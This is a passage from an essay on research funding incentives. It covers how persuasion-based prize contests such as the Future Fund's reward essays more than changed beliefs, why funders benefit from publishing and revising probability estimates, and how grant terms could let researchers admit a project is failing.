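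Both contests paid people for persuading someone else, so a researcher who gave up an old belief earned nothing unless they could turn their reasons into a winning essay. The Future Fund also based its payments on how much its views changed, and an exaggerated argument can change them as much as a sound one. A funder could reduce this problem by withholding part of the prize until it knows whether the new view has held up.

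The Future Fund's published probabilities may have been the more useful part of its contest. Once a funder publishes a probability, outsiders can ask for its current estimate, and grant recipients can see whether it revises its beliefs in public. The most influential funder in a field can publish and revise its estimates at less risk than any junior researcher.

A researcher who loses faith in a project halfway through a two-year grant has a financial reason to say nothing until the grant ends. A donor could reduce this incentive by promising that anyone who concludes that a funded project won't work, and publishes the reasons, can spend the rest of the grant on something else. Some people might then abandon difficult projects too early, so the donor would need to read the reasons before releasing the money.
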